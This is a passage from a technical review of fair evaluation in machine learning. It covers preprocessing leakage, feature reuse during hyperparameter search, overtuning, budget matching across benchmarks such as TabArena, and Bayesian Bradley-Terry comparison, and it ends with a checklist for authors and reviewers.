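An ECFP fingerprint depends on one molecule only. Adding or removing other molecules doesn't change it, so computing it for the whole dataset before splitting reveals nothing about the test data. Many other feature steps learn something from the data:

| Feature step | What it depends on | When to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| ECFP, RDKit and similar fingerprints | One molecule | No fitting needed |
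| tf-idf weights, principal components, scaling | Other examples | In every training fold |
| Target encoding, choosing columns by their link to the label | Other examples and their labels | In every training fold |

Not every fingerprint belongs in the first row. The reference collection for Sort & Slice, for example, should contain only training molecules.

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, recommend learning the transformation from the training fold, training the classifier on the transformed training fold, and then applying both, unchanged, to the validation fold. Pipeline tools such as scikit-learn's do this automatically if the transformation is inside the pipeline.

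Steps that use labels can do the most obvious damage. If target encoding uses the full dataset, it replaces a product code that occurs only once with that row's own label. If the row is in the validation set, its label is then one of the model's inputs. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leaks in biomedical studies, notes that selecting genes before splitting the data can greatly inflate scores even with a simple classifier.

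Preprocessing steps that ignore labels can still bias validation scores if analysts run them on the whole dataset before splitting it, although a standard statistics textbook says that this is acceptable. Moscovich and Rosset show this bias for three steps: keeping the columns with the highest variance, merging rare categories, and rescaling. The bias can go in either direction. For example, if a validation row has an extreme value in some column, that column is more likely to be among those with the highest variance. Keeping it may improve the prediction for that row, because the column matters so much there, or worsen it, because the extreme value multiplies any error in the column's weight. Moscovich and Rosset checked 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated predictions and found that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first.

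They did not test tf-idf. In the earlier example of four sentences, "second" occurs in only one. If that sentence is the validation fold, a vectorizer fitted on all four sentences has a column for the word, but one fitted on the other three does not. Because the software scales each row to length 1, the extra column shrinks the sentence's other weights. With thousands of documents, such effects are probably tiny, but refitting tf-idf takes so little time that there is no good reason to skip it.

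### Reusing features

Refitting takes a lot of computation only if the software repeats work it has already done. Adamczyk and Staniszewski (2026), in a paper on version 2.0 of the scikit-fingerprints library, count the repetitions for the RDKit fingerprint and a random forest. Their small grid has four fingerprint settings (bits or counts, each at two lengths) and three forest settings. A plain grid search with five folds recomputes the fingerprints for every combination and fold, or 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 times. Their library computes them once per fingerprint setting, or 4 times.

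| Number of feature computations | Small grid | Large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Feature settings × classifier settings | 4 × 3 | 6 × 27 |
| Plain grid search, five folds | 60 | 810 |
| Reuse within each fold, for fitted features | 20 | 30 |
| Reuse across folds, for fingerprints | 4 | 6 |

The refitting rule requires computing fitted features once for each setting and fold, as in the third row, but this still avoids most of the work. Adding five outer folds multiplies the second and third rows by five. The last row can stay the same because one stored fingerprint can be reused in every fold.

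On 10,000 molecules from the HIV dataset, reuse saved almost 9.5 minutes on a desktop computer. If that figure is for the large grid, which seems likely, each of the 804 avoided computations would have taken about 0.7 seconds. The forests still need 810 training runs, which reuse does not speed up.

How much reuse helps depends on where the time goes. If computing the features takes time a, training a classifier takes time b, and there are C classifier settings for each feature setting, then reuse within a fold speeds up the search by a factor of

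C(a + b) / (a + Cb).

With 27 classifier settings, computing the features once and reusing them is 8.0 times as fast as recomputing them for every setting if the features take ten times as long as the classifier, 1.9 times as fast if they take equally long, and 1.1 times as fast if the features take a tenth as long.

Li, Sparks and colleagues (2019) used times recorded in real runs to estimate how much reusing the results of shared steps speeds up tuning (*Exploiting Reuse in Pipeline-Aware Hyperparameter Tuning*). For 100 configurations of a text pipeline, they estimated that reuse made the search about 70 times as fast on 20 Newsgroups and more than 40 times as fast on Amazon reviews, because splitting the text into words and building n-grams took most of the time. On a speech task with slow training, the search was only about twice as fast. Limited memory can reduce these gains because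 many programs make room by deleting the results they used longest ago, which can include those from the early steps that took longest to compute.

Reusing a step's stored output is safe when the input data and settings are the same and the step always gives the same output. *On Precomputation and Caching in Information Retrieval Experiments with Pipeline Architectures* (2025) points out that stored results hide random variation. If a neural feature extractor gives slightly different vectors each time, a search that reuses one stored set will make the pipeline look more stable than it is.

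Researchers can save more computation by choosing one stage's settings before testing the next, but they may miss the best combination. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026) stores the outputs of each stage of a language-model pipeline, selects that stage's settings, and runs the next stage only on the selected version. It judges each stage by its own output, for instance by checking whether the right answer is still among the candidates. This works well if good intermediate output leads to good final output, but it would miss features that look worse at first and help after the classifier's settings change.

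### Choosing which configurations to try

Grid search tries every combination of a few values per setting. The same feature settings recur across combinations, so computed features can be reused, but the number of combinations multiplies with each new setting. The 27 forest configurations in the large grid cover only three values for each of three settings. If just one of those settings matters, the search has effectively tested only three options.

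Random search draws every setting afresh for each trial, so 27 trials test up to 27 values of the setting that matters. But feature settings drawn from a continuous range almost never repeat, so there is nothing to reuse. Li and colleagues propose a compromise called gridded random search, which draws a handful of feature settings and then several new classifier settings for each. They compared it with random search on 20 datasets, using 100 configurations each time. The average difference in accuracy was below one point on 19 datasets, and random search was 2.9 points better on the other.

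The tree-structured Parzen estimator, which Yogatama and Smith used for text, favours settings that are common in the better earlier trials and rare in the worse ones. For a choice between options, it counts how often each occurs in a group and adds a small constant so that no option has zero probability. Suppose binary weighting occurs in four of the five better trials and five of the 20 worse ones. With three weighting options and a constant of 1, its estimated probabilities are 5/8 and 6/23, a ratio of 2.4. Plain counts occur in none of the better trials and eight of the worse, so their probabilities are 1/8 and 9/23, a ratio of 0.3. For a number such as C, the method places a bell curve around each value tried in a group and adds the curves up. It then draws many candidates from the better group's distribution and runs the one with the highest ratio. "Tree-structured" means that it ignores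 settings that don't apply to a given candidate.

The simplest version treats settings as independent, so it multiplies their separate probabilities. It can therefore be slow to detect that word pairs work well only with strong regularization.

Early stopping saves time by ending weak trials before they finish training. In successive halving, every configuration gets a little training, the best fraction continues with more, and the rest stop. Li and colleagues give an example that starts with 16 configurations and keeps the best quarter after each round. If fully training one configuration takes R units of compute, each of the three rounds takes R in total (16 × R/16, 4 × R/4, then R), so the search takes 3R instead of 16R. Median pruning, a simpler method, stops a trial if its interim score is worse than the median of earlier trials at the same point. In the study by Nigam and colleagues,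 it stopped 26 to 35 of the 40 trials for each neural network. According to *PathBench-MIL* (2025), which tunes classifiers for microscope images of tissue, a trial with early stopping takes on average 5% to 30% of the compute needed for full training.

Early stopping also increases the speed-up from reuse, because it shrinks the share of time spent on training. In the speech task, the speed-up rose from a factor of two to more than eight with successive halving, and to over 17 with more configurations and harsher stopping.

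A search that stops weak configurations early may reject one that starts slowly but finishes well. Nigam and colleagues trained for at most 12 passes through the data during the search, but for up to 300 afterwards. If the search saves time by training on fewer examples, it may also reject large feature sets that are useful only with the full dataset. Rerunning a few of the stopped configurations in full takes little extra compute and can reveal these mistakes.

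### Cutting the search space

A smaller search space needs fewer trials and makes the result depend less on luck. The obvious settings to tune first are those that have mattered most elsewhere. For fingerprints, this means comparing bits with counts before trying more radii. In Yogatama and Smith's eight text tasks, the selected configurations nearly always used binary weighting and usually kept stop words. Fixing both settings would cut the 36 text representations to six, one for each n-gram range. With 13 values of C, the full grid would shrink from 468 configurations to 78.

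Published gains, such as those Adamczyk and Ludynia measured with an untuned forest, are only a guide to which settings to drop from the search. Settings that probably depend on each other, such as n-gram lengths and regularization strength, should stay in the search together.

Researchers can also learn a better default from other datasets, as Probst and colleagues did for classifiers, and include the feature settings in it. They must exclude the dataset under test, or its answers will influence the new default. A good first set of trials is a short list of the configurations that did best on the other datasets, plus the software's own default so that the search can fall back on it.

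### Small datasets and simpler cross-validation

A search on a small dataset can make a pipeline worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs. At each point in a search, they tracked the leader, the configuration with the best validation result so far. A search has overtuned if its final leader has a higher test error than an earlier one. For example, if the first configuration has a test error of 20%, a later leader 16% and the final leader 17%, the search has lost a quarter of the improvement it had found.

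In 38.5% of the runs, no leading configuration ever improved the test score by 0.001 or more, so there was often little to gain from tuning. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first configuration or default.

Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each. In this model, the odds of overtuning roughly double over the first half of the search and then level off. The odds are about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500, and about five times as high for CatBoost as for the elastic net. These odds are not a reason to avoid searching, because an overtuned search can still find a configuration that performs much better than the default.

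Improving validation helped more than ending the search early, which had only a small effect. Compared with a single validation set, five-fold cross-validation reduced the gap between the chosen configuration and the best one tried by 0.0058, on scales where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Repeating the cross-validation five times reduced the gap by 0.0074, so one round gives about four fifths of the benefit with a fifth of the computation. One reviewed study found that setting aside extra data for the final choice made results worse because less data remained for the search.

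Even with careful tuning, results from a very small test set are unreliable. Nigam and colleagues had purified measurements for only 163 molecules, and used a single split with 25 for validation and 24 for testing. A linear model trained on these measurements alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the test results, while one also trained on cheaper measurements scored −0.01. On 84 molecules made later, the first model scored −0.03 and the second 0.35. The later molecules had been selected by another model and may have differed from the first set, so chance is not the only possible explanation for the reversal.

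Nested cross-validation makes better use of scarce data, but it multiplies the computation by the number of outer folds. Wainer and Cawley tested whether practitioners could instead choose a classifier with "flat" cross-validation, which uses the same score to select both the settings and the classifier. On 115 two-class datasets, the two methods picked the same classifier 71% of the time when choosing among random forests, support vector machines and gradient boosting, and 62% of the time when choosing among 12 classifiers. When they disagreed, the two choices usually did about equally well on new data.

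That is good evidence for someone who just needs a classifier that works, but Wainer and Cawley say it doesn't extend to claims that one method is better than another. Nested cross-validation ranked the random forest first on average, then the support vector machine, then gradient boosting. Flat cross-validation reversed that order. Gradient boosting had three settings to tune, one more than either rival, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that the extra setting caused it to over-fit the validation folds. A joint search can easily have six or more settings, so flat scores are a risky way to rank a fully tuned pipeline against one with fewer settings. None of their datasets came from text.

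## How to set equal budgets and report rankings

A fair comparison requires tuning every pipeline properly, not just one. Budgets can be matched by number of trials, compute, wall-clock time or the human effort spent designing the search space, and each choice favours a different kind of method.

### What can be equal

Suppose method A has one setting and takes ten minutes to train, while method B has two settings and takes one minute. A fifth of the values in each setting's range are good, and a method does well only if all its settings have good values. A random trial then succeeds with probability p = 1/5 for A and 1/25 for B. The chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

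| Rule | Trials of A | Trials of B | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials each | 20 | 20 | 99% | 56% |
| 20 minutes of compute each | 2 | 20 | 36% | 56% |

Giving A and B the same number of trials favours A, which has fewer settings to tune. B has the advantage when they get the same amount of compute, because it needs less compute to train. B's search is the same in both rows.

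Wall-clock time also depends on the hardware. With ten machines, A's 20 trials take 20 minutes instead of 200. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gave each configuration one hour to train on each split of a dataset. About 16% of the runs of two neural networks, TabM and ModernNCA, hit that limit on ordinary processors, compared with fewer than 0.1% on a graphics card.

A tight budget can hold back some methods much more than others. The TabZilla benchmark allowed at most 30 trials per model, with strict limits on time and memory, and a simple neural network had an average rank of 10.8. In their study of data repositories, Tschalzev and colleagues reran the network on the same data with 100 trials, and its average rank improved to 6.1. With five-fold cross-validation instead of a single validation set, it improved to 2.1, ahead of every model in the original results. XGBoost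 gained less, from 5.6 to 1.8. Some of the gain from cross-validation comes from averaging the predictions of the five models it trains, so tuning doesn't explain all of it. By the time of the rerun, at least five other papers had compared their methods only with TabZilla's stored scores.

Human effort is the hardest resource to equalise. For most of the neural networks in TabArena, the search spaces came from the methods' inventors, while Erickson and colleagues adapted earlier search spaces for the older tree methods. It's hard to say which side benefits, because inventors know their own methods well, but the hyperparameter ranges for older methods are familiar. Hayler and colleagues don't allow search spaces designed for a particular dataset, but they do allow broad differences based on dataset size. Budgets are even harder to equalise for pretrained models, because their developers use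 most of the effort and compute before the benchmark's budget starts.

A sensible choice is to equalise the resource that the intended users are likely to run short of, and to record the others. Hayler and colleagues chose compute, and set the number of trials for each method to make total compute roughly equal. They acknowledge that running times still differ a lot, which could favour the more computationally demanding methods. Plotting the expected best score against the budget, as described earlier, lets readers with other limits draw their own conclusions.

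### Defaults or tuned settings

Many people run a method with its default settings, and for them the default score is the relevant one. Developers choose those settings, so it is reasonable to credit them for good ones. Running only the defaults also avoids the compute a search requires and the risk that the search over-fits the validation data.

A default score depends on the software as well as the algorithm, as with the random forests in R and Weka. Defaults can also hide a large search, since the inventors of a new method may have spent months choosing them. The maintainers of an old library, meanwhile, may keep poor defaults so that existing programs behave the same. Erickson and colleagues warn that developers could even fit a model's settings to the TabArena datasets.

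Tuned scores better show what a method can achieve, and they stop one bad default from ruining a good method's rank. But they take far more compute and hold only for the search space and budget the researchers used.

Readers who plan to use a method's default settings need the ranking under default settings, while those who can tune for a week need the ranking after tuning.

### The rules of current benchmarks

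Erickson and colleagues run each tunable model in TabArena with its default settings and 200 random configurations, then choose among these by eight-fold cross-validation. They repeat this on nine train-test splits, or 30 for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows. The leaderboard has up to three entries per model: the default, the best single configuration, and a weighted ensemble of several configurations. The table gives Elo ratings from the first version, where the default random forest has 1,000 points by definition. The last column is the median training time for the full search, in seconds per 1,000 rows.

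| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 1,658 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 | 3,286 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 6,565 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 693 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 417 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 373 |

The rankings change with tuning and ensembling. LightGBM is fifth of these six at its defaults and third after tuning. RealMLP is third at its defaults, fifth with one tuned configuration and first with an ensemble. Its lead over TabM is then only 17 points, and each rating has a 95% interval of roughly 25 points either way.

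All the tunable models get the same number of trials, but RealMLP's search took almost 16 times as long as LightGBM's on the same kind of processor. With LightGBM's compute, RealMLP could have tried about 13 configurations. Erickson and colleagues found that it overtakes the boosted trees only with ensembles of 25 or more, so it would probably have lost its lead if every model had been limited to LightGBM's compute.

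TabArena's rules leave out feature engineering, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that adding it could change the ranking. The experiments with TabPrep suggest they are right.

*Beyond IID* (2026) extends TabArena with BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. In some of them, the test rows come from a later period or from a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data. Tuning on the larger datasets takes a lot of compute, so each traditional model gets only 25 random configurations. The pretrained models run untuned, and two of them get a 12-hour time limit instead of four hours because they can't stop early. Among models run with default settings, the pretrained ones do best on average. But tuned traditional models beat them on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and on datasets where the test rows come from new groups.

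BeyondArena also provides direct evidence that choices at the feature stage can change rankings. Some of its datasets have a column that identifies each row's group, which the standard preprocessing removes if every row has a different value. When the researchers kept the column, the new model ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original (Kendall's τ). On datasets with long texts, tf-idf usually gave better predictions than the benchmark's neural text encoder, but the ranking hardly changed. *Beyond IID* recommends including preprocessing in the search for text and grouped data.

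The newest leaders are pretrained models. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September technical report, reports that its model has the best result on BeyondArena's core version, which uses fewer splits. Its developers used a slightly different procedure for the grouped datasets than the benchmark now does. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* page, an unofficial copy of the live TabArena leaderboard, lists the earlier TabPFN-3 as the best single model, at its default settings. Its rivals were tuned with a full search, so unequal tuning on the benchmark can't explain its lead.

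For relational databases, Hayler and colleagues separate "models", which must use the benchmark's standard search, from "systems", which may use their own tuning procedures. TabPFN-Rel ranks first among the models, but RT-PluRel, which has its own tuning procedure, ranks first when systems are included. A separate list for models stops readers from crediting a network with gains that may come from how its developers tuned it.

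### When a difference is large enough to count

Repeating a run with new random seeds shows how much the result varies with training, but not with the choice of test examples. Measuring the latter takes several train-test splits, which should be the same for all the methods being compared. In an example from *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022), LightGBM has an accuracy of 52.5% and XGBoost 52.4%. Each wins on two of the four folds, and the scores vary by two to three points between folds. Wainer proposes treating such a result as a tie.

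Cross-validation folds also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because their training sets overlap. Let s be the standard deviation of the differences between two methods over k folds, and ρ the correlation between folds. The standard error of the average difference is then

s · √(1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ)),

instead of the usual s/√k. A common rule of thumb, which Praski and colleagues used in their follow-up test, sets ρ to 1/k. With five folds and s = 1 point, the standard error is 0.67 points, compared with 0.45 from the usual formula.

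Combining datasets raises another problem, since an error in dollars on house prices can't be averaged with an error in points on wine quality. Average ranks avoid this by using only the order of the methods on each dataset, but they depend on which other methods are included. Suppose A beats B on three of five datasets, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Then the report adds three methods that rank below both A and B on those three datasets, and between B and A on the other two. A's ranks are now 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, which average 2.6, while B's average is still 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither method's scores have changed.

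### The Bayesian Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every method i a strength βᵢ, and the probability that i beats j on a dataset is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale. RealMLP's 17-point lead over TabM, for example, means a 52% chance of winning.

Wainer's Bayesian version assumes that the strengths come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and an unknown spread. This pulls extreme estimates towards the middle when there are few datasets. The method then draws thousands of sets of strengths that are plausible given the observed wins and losses, and calculates the probability above for each set. Wainer also defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of probabilities so close to one half that the difference doesn't matter in practice. Wainer suggests a range of 0.45 to 0.55 but describes it as somewhat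 arbitrary.

Praski and colleagues turn these draws into a verdict as follows:

1. If at least 95% of the draws lie in the region, the two methods are practically equivalent.
2. Otherwise, if at least 95% of the draws are above 0.5, method i is better, and if at most 5% are, it is worse.
3. In all other cases, the evidence is inconclusive.

Wainer's example compares five classifiers, all at their default settings, on 20 datasets. The results below are for XGBoost and apply Praski and colleagues' rule to Wainer's region. Half of the ties, rounded up, count as wins for each side, so the totals can exceed 20.

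| XGBoost against | Wins and losses | Estimated chance of winning | Draws above 0.5 | Draws in the region | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 10–11 | 0.51 | 56% | 49% | Inconclusive |
| Support vector machine | 12–9 | 0.56 | 82% | 37% | Inconclusive |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 15–6 | 0.72 | 100% | 1% | Better |
| Decision tree | 19–2 | 0.83 | 100% | 0% | Better |

A 0.72 chance of winning corresponds to a difference in strength of ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94. XGBoost won 90% of its comparisons with the decision tree, but the model estimates its chance of winning at only 83% because 20 datasets is a small sample. XGBoost lost to LightGBM 10–11, but the model rates XGBoost slightly higher because it did better against the other three.

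LightGBM and XGBoost are almost level, but the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "equivalent" because showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If two methods each win half the time and there is no other evidence, it takes about 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 384 datasets for 95% of the draws to fall between 0.45 and 0.55. Widening the region to between 0.35 and 0.65 reduces this to about 43.

Praski and colleagues used this wider region for their 25 molecular datasets, partly to avoid false claims that one model is better. They also count every tie as a full win for both sides, which adds comparisons and makes equivalence easier to declare. Even so, their rule rates CheMeleon as better than the ECFP fingerprint when its estimated chance of winning, 64%, lies inside the region, because fewer than 95% of the draws fall inside it. Under another rule they report, which requires an estimate above 70%,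 the result is inconclusive. Readers therefore need the probability as well as the verdict.

If every method runs on every dataset and there are no ties, the model's most likely strengths put the methods in the same order as their average ranks, so B would still overtake A in the earlier example. But the model adds a measure of uncertainty and a simple way to handle missing results, which count as neither wins nor losses. TabArena's full leaderboard instead replaces missing results with the default random forest's score, which penalises methods that can't run on every dataset.

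The model counts wins but not their size, so reports should include the score differences alongside its results. Like the error bars in the comparison of SGD and Adam, it can't reveal poor tuning.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Tschalzev and colleagues recommend that every study on tabular data include LightGBM as a reference, tuned with 100 trials, five-fold cross-validation, no time limit and a search space that practitioners already use. A trivial baseline is also useful. Hayler and colleagues included one that predicts a constant for each customer or other entity, based only on its past labels, and it beat each of the graph networks RelGNN and RelGT on four of 21 tasks.

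| Check | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| The paper lists the settings of both stages, with the range searched or the fixed value. | Researchers tune the classifier and leave the features at their defaults. |
| The search includes options known to matter, such as counts or bits, and scaled or unscaled features. | A long search never reaches the good configurations. |
| The paper states which resource is equal and records trials, compute and hardware for every method. | A larger search looks like a better method. |
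| Every method has a default score and a tuned score. | A tuned new method beats baselines that nobody tuned. |
| The authors reran the baselines, or checked their scores against the best published ones. | A weak score spreads from paper to paper. |
| The comparison includes a well-tuned reference and a trivial baseline. | The new method wins only because all its rivals are weak. |
| Steps that learn from the data, such as tf-idf or target encoding, are fitted on the training folds only. | Information from the validation or test data leaks into the features. |
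| The authors chose settings, prompts and model variants without the test data. | The reported score benefits from selection bias. |
| All methods use the same splits, and the paper reports variation over splits and seeds. | One lucky split or seed decides the ranking. |
| The paper shows which results are missing and how the ranking treats them. | Filled-in scores decide a method's rank. |
| The authors fixed the tie threshold and the region of equivalence before seeing the results. | They adjust the rule until it gives the verdict they want. |
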